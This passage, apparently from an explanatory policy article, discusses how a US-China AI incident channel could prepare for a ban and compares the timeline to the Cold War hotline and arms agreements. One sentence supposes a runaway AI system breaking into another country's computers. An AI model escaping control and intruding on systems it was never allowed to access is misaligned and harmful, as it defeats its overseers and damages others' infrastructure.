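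An incident channel could still help to prepare for a ban. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant quoted by VOA, says both governments would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents, and then have to agree on which ones to disclose to each other. A ban would need similar reporting and agreement on what counts as a violation. If one country's runaway AI system broke into the other's computers, the channel might also help its government explain that the break-in was not deliberate.

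The Cold War offers a rough guide to how long the next step might take. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Nine years later, in 1972, they signed their first agreements to limit long-range missiles and missile defences. At that pace, the United States and China would agree on limits for AI in about 2035.
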